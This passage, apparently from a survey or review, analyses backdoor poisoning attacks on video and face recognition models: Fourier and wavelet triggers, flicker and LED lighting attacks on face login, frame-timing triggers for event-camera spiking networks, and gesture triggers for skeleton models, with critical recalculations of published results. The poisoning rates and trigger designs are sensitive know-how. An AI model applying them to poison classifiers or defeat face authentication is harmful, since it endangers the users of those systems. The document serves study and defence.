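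The evidence for these thresholds is thin. Guo, Tondi and Barni published sample videos but describe no test in which independent viewers tried to pick out the triggered ones. The account of frequency is also inconsistent. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same attack, Guo writes that a lower frequency is less visible, but a page later that a cycle of 2 frames, the higher frequency, is less visible than a cycle of 8. Visibility presumably also varies with the screen, the room and the content of the video. A strength of 0.07 is probably hard to see for someone skimming through hundreds of face videos, but nobody in this line of work has measured whether a person who knew what to look for would notice it.

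*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) presents a closely related adversarial attack, which adds a uniform colour offset to each frame and changes the offset from one frame to the next. The paper lists the absence of any spatial pattern within a frame as one of the method's advantages. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes the offset as "practically unnoticed by the human observer". The offset must be small to go unnoticed, so the method penalises strong distortion while it searches for the pattern.

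A video at 25 frames per second cannot flicker faster than 12.5 Hz, and people can see strong flicker at that rate, so flicker that is too fast to see has to come from a lamp. According to *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023), an LED can switch on and off so quickly that people in the room see steady light. Many cameras, however, record a picture row by row, so the rows recorded while the LED is off appear as black stripes. People in the room don't notice the pattern, but it is visible in a single frame, which is the reverse of the blue trigger.

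### Later backdoors in face systems

Bhalerao and colleagues suggested that an attacker might introduce flicker through the lighting while a person enrols or logs in. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a similar attack that uses stripes. The attacker installs modified LEDs where people register their faces, so that the stored pictures contain a pattern of coloured stripes. Later the attacker stands under similar light and the system identifies them as the victim. The experiments covered open-source models and two commercial systems. The light varies over time, but the model receives a spatial trigger contained in each picture. The attack also targets identity recognition, not liveness detection.

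The blue flicker was digital. Guo left a version with real lighting for future work and noted that the attacker would need to know the camera's frame rate and whether the camera filters out flicker.

Later work on anti-spoofing has taken a different approach. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack that uses a neural network to hide features of one particular spoof picture, such as a face shown on a phone, inside pictures of live people, which look almost unchanged. The attacker replaces some of the live training images with these pictures, and the labels stay correct. A detector trained on them may then accept the chosen spoof picture as live. The picture itself is the trigger, so the attacker adds nothing to it at login.

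Iwamatsu and colleagues tested two detectors that judge single images, so this is not a temporal trigger. On the SiW data set, the ASR reached 100 percent for both detectors, but only after they replaced 50 to 60 percent of the images (apparently a share of the live class). The average error on ordinary inputs did not increase for one detector. For the other it rose from 12.7 to 19.1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that it showed "almost no change". On the OULU-NPU data set, the ASR was only 43 percent with 80 percent of the images replaced.

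## Triggers spread over a clip by a Fourier or wavelet transform

The blue flicker is a single wave that repeats every two frames and changes the whole picture uniformly at any moment. An attacker can instead add thousands of very weak waves, most of which also vary across the picture. Li and colleagues did this for action recognition and sign-language recognition in a paper that first appeared in 2023 and was published at the AAAI conference in 2024. They present it as the first general way to spread an imperceptible trigger over a video, although the flickers of 2019 and 2022 had already spread a faint change over time in face login.

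### Adding waves to a clip

A Fourier transform rewrites a clip as a sum of waves. Each wave has three frequencies: $k_0$ cycles over the length of the clip, $k_1$ over the height of the picture and $k_2$ over its width. A wave with $k_0 = 3$ and the other two at zero brightens and darkens the whole picture three times, while a wave with $k_0 = 0$ is a still pattern of stripes. Each wave has a coefficient, a number that measures how much of that wave the clip contains. A clip of 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels has 1,605,632 pixel values in each colour channel and the same number of coefficients, and an inverse transform can rebuild the clip from them exactly.

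The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker writes the clip $v$ as a weighted sum $\sum_n r_n b_n$, where each $b_n$ is a building block (here, a wave) and $r_n$ is its coefficient.
2. The attacker chooses a set $I$ of coefficients and adds the same number $\delta$ to each.
3. The attacker transforms back and turns the result into a valid video, an operation written $\Pi$. Changing only some Fourier coefficients gives complex numbers, so the attacker takes their magnitudes and cuts off anything outside the range of pixel values, 0 to 255.

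In one line, with $\mathbb{1}\{n \in I\}$ equal to 1 for the chosen coefficients and 0 for the others:

$$B_{I,\delta}(v) = \Pi\left(\sum_{n}\left(r_n + \delta\,\mathbb{1}\{n \in I\}\right) b_n\right)$$

The formula looks as if the trigger depended on the clip, but the sum splits in two:

$$B_{I,\delta}(v) = \Pi\Big(v + \delta \sum_{n \in I} b_n\Big)$$

The second term does not depend on the video, so apart from the effects of $\Pi$, the attacker adds the same pattern to every clip. The transform is only a way to design that pattern. The attack is therefore an instance of $x'_t = x_t + \delta_t$, the general form of a distributed trigger.

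Li and colleagues used four transforms. They made the trigger with the Fourier transform in their main experiments. The cosine transform is similar but uses only real numbers. The wavelet transform (Daubechies 1, the simplest kind) works on small blocks of neighbouring pixels and records their sums and differences. The random transform replaces the waves with three random matrices, one each for time, height and width.

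The value of $\delta$ is 50,000 for the Fourier transform, 50 for cosine, 30 for random and 10 for wavelet. Much of that gap is probably due to scaling. Fourier coefficients in their usual form grow with the number of pixels, and 50,000 would be about 39 in a version scaled to preserve energy.

### Results with a fifth of the training videos

Li and colleagues used 32-frame clips from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and a Greek Sign Language (GSL) collection, from which they randomly chose 50 of the 310 signs. They trained four 3D convolutional networks for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). In their poisoned-label attack, they added the trigger to a random 20 percent of the training videos in each class and labelled those videos as class 0.

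With 101 classes of equal size, moving a fifth of each of the other 100 classes into the target class makes it more than 20 times as large as any of them. Anyone could notice this by counting the labels, without looking at a frame.

Each cell below gives clean accuracy without and with poisoning, then the attack success rate (ASR), all in percent.

| Model | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | GSL |
|---|---|---|---|
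| SlowFast | 84.5 → 81.0; ASR 97.9 | 60.6 → 59.8; ASR 97.6 | 95.3 → 89.6; ASR 99.9 |
| R(2+1)D | 77.4 → 69.9; ASR 99.4 | 53.6 → 53.0; ASR 99.6 | 95.6 → 91.1; ASR 100.0 |
| S3D | 90.6 → 90.3; ASR 96.9 | 69.3 → 67.5; ASR 90.4 | 95.4 → 93.8; ASR 100.0 |
| I3D | 89.0 → 87.5; ASR 97.3 | 66.6 → 59.0; ASR 85.0 | 94.2 → 92.2; ASR 99.5 |

The ASR exceeds 95 percent in 10 of the 12 cases. Li and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned model assigns triggered videos to class 0. This omission matters less here than for face login, where the detector had only two classes.

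Clean accuracy falls by about 3 points on average, but some losses are much larger. R(2+1)D loses 7.5 points on UCF-101, and I3D loses 7.6 on HMDB-51. On the sign-language data, SlowFast's error rate more than doubles, from 4.7 to 10.4 percent. A victim who trains on a public data set could become suspicious after comparing such figures with published results, but one who trains on private recordings may have no results to compare them with.

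R(2+1)D's accuracy on UCF-101 fell to 67.8 percent with the cosine trigger and 67.6 percent with the wavelet trigger, so the drop is not a fluke of one training run. Li and colleagues think this network learns the backdoor before it learns the actions. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, SlowFast scored 85.7 percent after cosine poisoning, higher than the 84.5 percent it scored without poisoning.

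The cosine and wavelet triggers had an ASR of at least 96.5 percent in every test on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The Fourier trigger's lowest ASR was 85.0 percent, for I3D on HMDB-51. There, the cosine trigger reached 96.8 percent and the wavelet trigger 99.4, with a loss of less than 2 points in clean accuracy. On the same dataset, however, they lowered the clean accuracy of R(2+1)D by 10.3 and 8.6 points, respectively, while the Fourier trigger barely lowered it. The random transform was slow to compute, so it was tested only with SlowFast on UCF-101, where it had an ASR of 90.5 percent and a clean accuracy of 78.7 percent.

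A TimeSformer trained on 8-frame clips from UCF-101 had an ASR of 97.8 percent and a clean accuracy of 93.2 percent with the Fourier trigger. With the cosine trigger, the figures were 99.9 and 92.2 percent. There is no clean accuracy figure for an unpoisoned TimeSformer, so the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

### How large the change is

Two standard scores measure how far an altered picture is from the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error, the average of the squared pixel changes:

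$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a closer match to the original. It is about 48 dB if every pixel is off by 1 grey level on the scale from 0 to 255, and about 28 dB if every pixel is off by 10.

PSNR ignores the arrangement of the errors. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches $a$ and $b$ of the two pictures in average brightness ($\mu$), contrast ($\sigma$) and the degree to which their light and dark areas coincide ($\sigma_{ab}$):

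$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ only prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical patches score 1.

Both scores can be misleadingly high for a small, obvious trigger because they average over the whole frame. A white square of 21 by 21 pixels, for example, covers only 0.9 percent of the frame. Li and colleagues therefore computed the scores in windows of 28 by 28 pixels and used the worst window in their main comparison. In its worst window, the Fourier trigger scores 41.6 dB and 0.972, compared with 36.3 dB and 0.173 for the white square and 34.3 dB and 0.842 for a warping trigger. A sine pattern and a blended picture score 20.2 and 28.7 dB, though the paper's two tables differ on which score belongs to which trigger. Only FTrojan, the faint image trigger that Hammoud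 and colleagues also tested, scores higher than the Fourier trigger, with 47.4 dB and 0.982.

A value of $\delta$ as large as 50,000 and a barely visible change are easy to reconcile. By conservation of energy (Parseval's theorem), the squared changes to the pixels add up to the squared changes to the coefficients divided by $N$, the number of pixels. The trigger alters ten consecutive time frequencies and, at each one, 25 by 25 randomly chosen frequencies across the picture, or 6,250 coefficients in all. The mean squared change per pixel is then

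$$\frac{6{,}250 \times 50{,}000^2}{1{,}605{,}632^2} \approx 6.1$$

and its square root is about 2.5 grey levels. Taking magnitudes at the end keeps roughly the real half of this energy, which leaves 1.7 grey levels. So the typical change is about 2 levels out of 255. The corresponding PSNR lies between 40.3 and 43.3 dB, and the published average over all windows is 42.9.

Both scores are designed for still images. Shuffling the frames of the original and triggered clips in the same way would leave the scores unchanged, so they don't measure shimmer that appears only when the video plays. Li and colleagues base their claim about human observers on these two scores and a figure of example frames, and did not test it on viewers.

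### What makes the attack stronger or weaker

Li and colleagues varied four settings, all with the Fourier trigger on UCF-101.

The poisoning rate ranged from 1 to 40 percent of the training set. At 5 percent, SlowFast and R(2+1)D already had an ASR above 90 percent. At 1 percent, R(2+1)D still had an ASR of around 80 percent, but the other networks hardly learned the backdoor. Poisoning even 1 percent of the clips in every class would roughly double the size of the target class.

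The number of altered coefficients matters more when fewer training samples are poisoned, so the experiment used a poisoning rate of 5 percent. Altering 625 coefficients at each of the ten time frequencies, 1.2 percent of those available, gave an ASR of around 80 percent for SlowFast and R(2+1)D. S3D needed 7,225 at each, or 14 percent.

According to the appendix, that first setting has the same poisoning rate, number of coefficients, strength and time frequencies as the 5 percent setting in the poisoning-rate experiment, where the same two networks exceeded 90 percent. Only the random choices could differ, and they apparently moved the result by 10 points or more. Small differences between networks or transforms may therefore be due to chance.

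The strength $\delta$ ranged from 50 to 500,000 in tenfold steps, and the ASR rose with it, most steeply between 5,000 and 500,000. This makes sense because at 5,000 the average change is about 0.2 grey levels, and most of it disappears when the program rounds pixels to whole numbers. Li and colleagues call the choice of strength straightforward because a stronger trigger works better. But each tenfold increase lowers the PSNR by 20 dB. At 500,000 the PSNR would be about 23 dB, in the range of the sine pattern and the blended picture, which they describe as relatively obvious to the eye.

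The fourth setting was the position of the ten time frequencies, which started at 5, 15, 35, 60 or 90. The ASR fell as the frequencies rose, except for R(2+1)D, and starting points up to about 50 still worked. Li and colleagues say that low frequencies carry broad shapes and general illumination, so changing them produces more salient features. Trigger size cannot explain the difference, because the same $\delta$ adds the same energy at every frequency. The networks may instead respond more strongly to low frequencies, since 3D networks average over neighbouring frames and pixels as they go deeper, which weakens fast changes first.

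### Where in the clip the trigger lies

Li and colleagues base their case for this attack on the trigger being spread over time, stating on their conference poster that it "spans the entire video and thus evades existing backdoor detections". They do not report how much of the trigger falls in each frame.

The formula is enough to work this out, and the calculation that follows is not in their paper. A wave at a single time frequency does have the same size in every frame. The attack, however, adds the same $\delta$ to ten consecutive frequencies, and the ten waves start in step. In the first frame they all reinforce one another. A few frames later they have drifted apart and largely cancel, much as a group of people who begin clapping together at slightly different speeds soon produce a blur. The size of their sum in frame $t$, counted from 0, is

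$$|D(t)| = \left|\frac{\sin(10\pi t/32)}{\sin(\pi t/32)}\right|$$

which equals 10 at $t = 0$ and drops quickly. A Fourier transform treats the clip as a loop, so the last frames are neighbours of the first and share the pulse. The grey levels in the table assume that taking magnitudes halves the energy, as before.

| Frames (of 32) | Share of the trigger's energy | Typical change, in grey levels |
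|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 5.5 |
| 2 and 32 | 22% each | 4.7 |
| 3 and 31 | 7% each | 2.6 |
| The other 27 together | 10% | 0.6 |

Five of the 32 frames hold 90 percent of the trigger's energy. In the other 27, the change is so small that rounding partly erases it. An even spread would have put 16 percent of the energy in those five frames and changed every frame by 1.7 grey levels. The PSNR of the first frame alone would be about 33 dB, below the 34.3 dB of the warping trigger, which Li and colleagues also count among the relatively obvious triggers.

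This weakens the reason for expecting the trigger to escape inspection, although 5 grey levels of fine texture can still hide well in a busy picture. The first frame alone carries almost a third of the signal, so a check of that frame would encounter a stronger pattern than the clip's average. The single-frame patch of Hammoud and colleagues also suggests that a network doesn't need to combine evidence across the whole clip, although a patch is much easier to see.

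The published scores don't show whether the trigger is a pulse or an even spread, because the paper does not say how it calculated PSNR across frames. PSNR computed over the whole clip depends only on the total squared change, which is the same for both. If PSNR were instead computed for each frame and then averaged, the 27 frames that a pulse leaves nearly untouched would lift the average above 50 dB. The published figure is 42.9, so that would be evidence against a pulse.

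The wavelet trigger has an even clearer profile. In the definition that Li and colleagues use, each building block covers two frames, two rows and two columns, eight pixels in all. The trigger adds 10 to every coefficient with a time index from 12 to 21. Within a block the eight changes cancel in seven pixels and add up in the eighth:

$$10 \times \frac{8}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 28 \text{ grey levels}$$

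The result is a grid of dots in which one pixel in four becomes 28 levels brighter in frames 13, 15, 17, 19 and 21. The other 27 frames do not change. The PSNR of an affected frame is about 25 dB. Software often stores the sums and differences separately, and the same indices would then produce changes of 14 levels in 20 frames. The trigger does not span the whole video in either case. The wavelet trigger had the highest ASR in most comparisons with the other transforms, plausibly because its pattern is strong in a few frames.

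### Indices that do not fit

The Fourier calculation holds for any ten consecutive time frequencies, so it doesn't depend on the stated indices, which cannot be right as they stand. Li and colleagues give the time indices as 35 to 44, on an axis they define as the frames of the clip, but a clip of 32 frames has only 32 time frequencies, numbered 0 to 31. Their frequency experiments use indices up to 99, and the TimeSformer clips have only 8 frames. The AAAI version keeps the numbers 35 to 44, and the poster has no indices.

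Three readings suggest themselves, and each one runs into trouble.

The indices may wrap around, since a wave with 35 cycles over 32 frames takes the same values at the sampled moments as one with 3. Indices 35 to 44 would then mean 3 to 12 cycles, which fits the PSNR. But the band starting at 60 would contain the slowest waves, and the band starting at 5 would nearly coincide with the one starting at 35, so the steady decline of the ASR from low to high indices would make no sense.

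The time axis may have been longer. A five-second video at 25 frames per second has 125 frames, enough for every index in the paper. However, Li and colleagues write that they added all triggers after reducing the videos to 32 frames. The energy calculation also makes a longer time axis less likely, because with 100 time steps and the same $\delta$, the PSNR would be 50 dB or more.

The ten consecutive indices may instead belong to the height or width of the picture, which has 224 positions. One of the two sets of 25 random indices would then apply to the 32 frames, where it fits. But the experiment that varied the number of coefficients used sets of up to 85 indices, and the largest of these would not fit in 32 frames.

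Only the code that generated the triggers could show which of the three readings is correct. The choice hardly affects the conclusion about time, because under all three the trigger is concentrated at the start of the clip, where the attack makes every wave begin at the same point. With a longer axis, the pulse covers about the same share of the video, at its beginning and end. If 25 of the 32 time frequencies received the same $\delta$, the first frame alone would hold 78 percent of the energy.

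### Frequencies the attacker never used

Li and colleagues also found that the backdoor responds to triggers it was not trained on, an effect they call "collateral damage". They poisoned the networks with a trigger at frequencies 35 to 44, then tested them with the trigger's ten frequencies shifted lower or higher. Lower frequencies set off the backdoor in all four networks. The ASR declined at higher frequencies, falling quickly above 50 for SlowFast but staying high for R(2+1)D. With the cosine transform, the unintended frequencies that set off the backdoor were mainly in the middle of the range instead of at the low end.

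Their explanation is that the final step of the attack, which clips pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 255, slightly changes all the coefficients. During training, the network may then associate these changes with the target class as well. This can only be part of the explanation, because with an average change of about 2 grey levels, clipping affects only pixels that were already almost black or white, plus a few where the waves add up to a larger change.

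The pulse offers a simpler explanation, which the paper again does not consider. Moving the ten frequencies changes how the waves develop over time, but in the first frame every wave is at its starting point, whatever its frequency. The test trigger keeps the training trigger's frequencies across the picture, so it adds the same pattern to the first frame. In the neighbouring frames, the pattern is equally strong and differs only in phase. A network that had learned to recognise the first frame's pattern would respond to all of these triggers.

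This account does not explain why SlowFast stops responding at high frequencies. An experimenter could easily test the account directly by giving the poisoned network some clips with the trigger in only the first frame and others with the trigger in every frame except the first three and last two. If the trigger worked in the first set but not the second, the network would have learned something close to an image trigger.

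Li and colleagues suspect that collateral damage could help a defender, who would not need to guess the exact frequencies to set off the backdoor. They point to the warping trigger, where a similar side effect makes the backdoor easy to detect unless the attacker trains against that effect. In their own experiments, however, the Fourier trigger evaded all the detection methods they tried, which they had adapted from images.

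## Triggers made of frame timing, frame order or movement

The Fourier and wavelet triggers alter pixel values, mostly in a few frames. An attacker can instead leave the pixels unchanged and alter only when the frames appear. Viewers are used to videos that stall, skip or play at the wrong speed, so they may blame the change on a poor connection.

### A video that lags

Hammoud and colleagues built a trigger out of this kind of fault and called it frame lag. They describe it as a lagging video, with a lag of two frames on UCF-101 and three frames on HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds. In their supplement, Hammoud and colleagues add only that they altered two or three frames of each clip, which leaves two readings. For a hypothetical clip of ten frames, they are:

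| Version | Frames the model receives |
|---|---|
| Clean clip | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 |
| The whole video runs two frames late | 1 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| The picture freezes for two frames, then catches up | 1 2 3 4 4 4 7 8 9 10 |

Under both readings, every frame comes from the original video. The trigger changes only how often frames repeat, so frame lag retimes the clip and is not an order-only trigger.

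Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the whole training set and gave the poisoned videos wrong labels, as they did for their image triggers. With I3D, the attack success rate was 97.20 percent on UCF-101, 98.76 percent on HMDB-51 and 98.19 percent on Kinetics-Sounds. With SlowFast, it was 99.97 percent on UCF-101. Clean accuracy for I3D fell from 93.95 to 92.94 percent on UCF-101 and from 69.59 to 68.04 percent on HMDB-51, but rose from 81.41 to 82.51 percent on Kinetics-Sounds. The one-point drop on UCF-101 is small, but it is the largest in their main comparison of triggers on that data set.

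Copied frames give a network that compares neighbouring frames a clear signal to learn. Copies are identical at every pixel, whereas neighbouring frames of a normal recording nearly always differ a little, if only through sensor noise. Ordinary videos can also contain copies, for example when software converts a video from 25 to 30 frames per second by repeating every fifth frame.

It is unclear whether the backdoored model also assigns videos with ordinary stuttering to the target class, because Hammoud and colleagues tested only lag they had added themselves. If it does, this matters to the attacker as well as the victim, since the model would repeatedly misclassify videos as the target class and someone would eventually investigate.

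### Cameras that record changes

Researchers have taken timing triggers furthest with event cameras and the spiking networks that process their recordings. An event camera records an event whenever the brightness at a pixel rises or falls, noting the pixel's position, the time and the direction of the change. A waving hand therefore produces many events, and a still scene under steady light produces almost none. Each "frame" that the model receives is a table of the number of events at each pixel during one time slot.

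Each unit of a spiking network, or neuron, keeps a running total of its input that leaks away over time. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse and resets. If $X_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $V_{t-1}$ is what remained after the previous step, the new total is

$$H_t = \beta V_{t-1} + X_t$$

where $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share that survives from one step to the next. Input that arrives close together adds up before it can leak away, so the same amount of input can produce a pulse or no pulse depending on its timing.

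### Changing speed, adding a delay, swapping frames

The Rate, Latency and Jitter triggers of Miah and colleagues each have one adjustable setting: a speed factor $r$, a delay of $d$ frames, or the number of swapped pairs. The formulas for Rate and Latency are

$$\sigma_{\text{rate}}(t) = \min(\lfloor r t \rfloor,\ T-1), \qquad \sigma_{\text{lat}}(t) = \max(t-d,\ 0)$$

where $t$ counts frames from 0, $\sigma(t)$ is the original frame that now appears in position $t$, and $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ rounds down. For a recording of ten frames, numbered from 1, the three triggers give:

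| Trigger | Setting | Frames the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Half speed ($r = 0.5$) | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 |
| Rate | Slightly fast ($r = 1.2$) | 1 2 3 4 5 7 8 9 10 10 |
| Rate | Very fast ($r = 2.3$) | 1 3 5 7 10 10 10 10 10 10 |
| Rate | Tenth of normal speed ($r = 0.1$) | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Latency | Two frames | 1 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Jitter | One swap | 6 2 3 4 5 1 7 8 9 10 |
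| Jitter | Five swaps | 2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7 10 9 |

The three data sets are event-camera versions of image collections: N-MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10-DVS (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and N-Caltech101 (101 kinds of objects). When 10 percent of the whole training set was altered and mislabelled, nearly every setting of every trigger had an ASR close to 100 percent. The clearest exception was the slightly fast recording, with an ASR of 96.0 to 97.6 percent. Miah and colleagues note that it differs least from a recording at normal speed.

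Unpoisoned networks had a clean accuracy of 99.3 percent on N-MNIST, 71.0 on CIFAR10-DVS and 78.4 on N-Caltech101. Poisoning did not measurably lower clean accuracy on N-MNIST, and usually lowered it by 1 to 3 points on the other two data sets. Jitter lowered it more on N-Caltech101, by about 7, 4 and 9 points for three, four and five swaps. From three swaps on, the rule exchanges adjacent frames instead of distant ones, which may explain the larger losses. Since four swaps lowered accuracy less than three, some of the difference is probably chance variation between training runs.

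A test with fewer poisoned recordings separates the triggers more clearly. Miah and colleagues ran it on CIFAR10-DVS, and the poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set:

| Trigger | ASR at 1% | ASR at 2% | ASR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, $r = 0.1$ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Latency, one frame | 75.7 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Jitter, one swap | 52.2 | 87.9 | 98.7 |

Rate looks like the most efficient trigger in this test, but its setting makes the comparison uneven. With ten frames and $r = 0.1$, the formula returns the first frame every time, so the slowed-down recording is a single frame shown ten times. The network only has to learn that a completely frozen recording belongs to the target class. Latency only repeats one frame and drops another, and Jitter swaps two. The ranking may therefore reflect how much each setting disturbs the recording more than any advantage of changing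 the speed.

The best evidence that these networks detect exact timing comes from an experiment in which Miah and colleagues gave each of five target classes a different delay, from one to five frames. They altered 20 percent of the training set in total. The average ASR stayed above 99 percent on all three data sets, so the networks must have learned to tell the delays apart rather than only to detect a delay.

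Jitter did much worse, with an average ASR of 58 to 68 percent for five classes. The settings with three, four and five swaps share most of their swaps, so the network has little information to distinguish them. On N-Caltech101, the ASR of Jitter with three classes stayed near 66 percent even when Miah and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 10 to 50 percent. The average would be about that if two of the three classes worked and the third failed completely.

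Frame duration also affects ASR. When Miah and colleagues divided each CIFAR10-DVS recording into 20 frames instead of 10, a one-frame delay became half as long, and its ASR dropped to 76 percent.

### Moving events within a recording

Riaño and colleagues worked under clean labels. Each of their triggers gives every event a new time but keeps its pixel and direction, so the total number of events at each pixel stays the same. They divided the recordings into 16 frames and used three rules:

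- Concentrate squeezes all the events into a single frame and leaves the other 15 empty.
- Front-load moves the events towards the beginning, into the first four frames.
- Shift starts the recording eight frames in and wraps round to the beginning.

Riaño and colleagues used a convolutional network and a small transformer, with three data sets: N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and DVS-Gesture, which contains real hand and arm gestures. In the first two, they altered 10 percent of the target class, or 1 percent of each whole training set. DVS-Gesture has only 97 training recordings in the target class, and they altered half of them, about 4 percent of the whole set. Each table cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy in brackets, both in percent and averaged over three training runs.

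| Data set and network | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Concentrate | Front-load | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 99 | 100 (99) | 69 (99) | 22 (99) |
| N-MNIST, transformer | 99 | 100 (97) | 99 (98) | 0 (98) |
| DVS-Gesture, convolutional | 78 | 84 (77) | 73 (77) | 2 (77) |
| DVS-Gesture, transformer | 93 | 100 (70) | 53 (67) | 3 (68) |
| CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | 62 | 78 (54) | 100 (54) | 5 (55) |
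| CIFAR10-DVS, transformer | 60 | 63 (49) | 100 (46) | 4 (48) |

Distortion alone does not explain the successes, at least on N-MNIST, because an unpoisoned convolutional network assigned at most 1.2 percent of triggered digits to the target class. The results vary a lot between training runs. For Concentrate with the transformer on CIFAR10-DVS, the standard error is 31 points, half the ASR. The ASR also depends on the position of the burst. On DVS-Gesture with the convolutional network, Concentrate had an ASR of 82 percent with the burst in the first frame, 80 percent in the last and 18 percent in the middle.

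The transformer lost 23 to 26 points of clean accuracy on DVS-Gesture, and both networks lost 7 to 14 points on CIFAR10-DVS. A victim with any earlier result to compare would notice losses this large. The losses are nearly the same for all three triggers, even though Shift hardly installed a backdoor, so learning the backdoor cannot be their main cause.

One possible cause of the damage is the training procedure, in which the network trains first on clean data and then on the poisoned set. Riaño and colleagues trained the unpoisoned networks for the same total number of passes. A better control would run the same second phase on unaltered recordings to show whether the poisoned data or the extra phase is responsible.

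### Why a shift fails when a burst works

Concentrate and Front-load keep the events in their original order. Shift is the only one of the three that changes the frame order, and the only one that fails.

The reason is easier to see in a single neuron. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of the running total survives each step ($\beta = 0.5$) and that the neuron sends a pulse when the total reaches 1. It receives 1.6 units of input in all three cases:

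| When the input arrives | Running total | Pulses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in each of steps 1 to 4 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 | None |
| 1.6 in step 1 | 1.60 | One |
| 0.4 in each of steps 5 to 8 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 | None |

Squeezing the input into one step makes a silent neuron fire, but moving the input four steps later does not. A neuron that already fires would fire in the same way, only later. The networks of Riaño and colleagues average their class scores over all 16 steps, so a late response counts as much as an early one. The delay therefore gives a poisoned network almost nothing to associate with the target class.

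In a real recording of 16 frames, a shift by eight breaks one of the 15 pairs of neighbouring frames and joins the old last frame to the old first one. A neuron whose stored input decays quickly recovers from this break within a few steps. In Miah and colleagues' ten-frame recordings, a single Jitter swap breaks three of the nine pairs, and five swaps break all nine. Latency keeps most pairs intact but repeats a frame, so the same pixels send the same input for several steps in a row and the neurons' stored input builds up.

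The highest ASR for Shift, 22 percent, fits this account, though one case in six is weak evidence. It comes from the convolutional network for N-MNIST, the only convolutional network in the study whose neurons do not leak. These neurons carry their totals across the whole recording, so the point at which the recording starts could affect them for longer. Riaño and colleagues suggest the seam or some peculiarity of the network as possible causes but do not determine which is responsible.

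The correct labels may also have made Shift less effective. Both event-camera studies altered only digital files. Riaño and colleagues mention that someone might reproduce a timing trigger in front of an event camera, but did not try it.

### Blur and moving patches

An attacker can use movement as a trigger either by imitating the traces it leaves in a picture or by making something actually move.

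The motion-blur trigger of Hammoud and colleagues imitates the smearing that occurs when a camera or an object moves during the exposure. They added this blur to five frames of each clip and poisoned the training set as before. The ASR with I3D was 99.92 percent on UCF-101, 97.52 percent on HMDB-51 and 99.22 percent on Kinetics-Sounds. Clean accuracy on UCF-101 was 93.97 percent, compared with 93.95 percent without poisoning. TSM and SlowFast also had ASRs above 99 percent on UCF-101.

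These numbers are slightly better than those for frame lag on two of the three data sets, but the trigger is less temporal. The blur lies in the pixels of each altered frame, and its construction does not depend on the order of the frames. Five blurred frames could be enough to activate the backdoor in a network that scores each frame separately and averages the results.

A defender might detect this trigger more easily by comparing frames than by examining each one separately. Real camera shake blurs the picture and also shifts it from one frame to the next. A filter that only blurs leaves everything in place, so the frames before, during and after the blur would line up too well for real shake. Nobody has tested such a check against this trigger.

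A compression glitch, the third natural-looking fault that Hammoud and colleagues tried, also affects five frames and performed about as well, with 99.87 percent on UCF-101. The success of all three suggests that a 3D network will readily learn almost any consistent disturbance if the attacker can change labels and poison a tenth of the data.

Hammoud and colleagues' patch moves, but it jumps between positions without following a path. Miah and colleagues tested two patch triggers from earlier work on spiking networks on event-camera data, one stationary and one moving. The stationary patch had an ASR of 100 percent on N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS and 98.42 percent on N-Caltech101. The moving patch had 100, 100 and 99.15 percent. Because both patches scored so close to the maximum, the comparison cannot show whether the networks used the movement.

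A trigger that consisted of movement would need a fixed path, such as that of a faint spot that always travels from left to right. Playing the clip backwards would be a useful control, because if the spot worked equally well travelling from right to left, the network would have learned the spot and not its direction.

### A gesture as the trigger

The most direct way to produce a movement trigger is for a person to perform the movement. *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies this in models that receive the coordinates of body joints instead of images. A depth camera or a pose-estimation program locates the joints in every frame, and the model classifies the action from how their coordinates change.

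Converting a video to a skeleton removes most of the triggers described so far. A white square, a blue flicker or a blurred background has no joints, so it can affect the model only by causing errors in the program that locates joints. The trigger has to be in the body's posture or movement.

Zheng and colleagues used small extra actions (nodding, bending sideways and crossing the hands) as triggers. They added these to existing skeleton recordings, so that a person in the training data appears to perform the trigger along with the labelled action. At test time, the attacker can activate the backdoor by nodding, for example. The researchers tested the attack with both wrong and correct labels, and added a method that strengthens the trigger when the labels are correct.

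Zheng and colleagues also tested the attack physically by filming people with a Kinect V2, a Microsoft depth camera. They extracted the skeletons and normalised the coordinates before giving them to the model, and they report that the attack worked on these recordings. This test is more demanding than adding a pattern to a file, because the person's performance, the camera and the program that estimates joints each introduce errors. However, the attack's developers made the recordings themselves, and success with one depth camera is weak evidence that the attack would work on systems that estimate skeletons from ordinary video.

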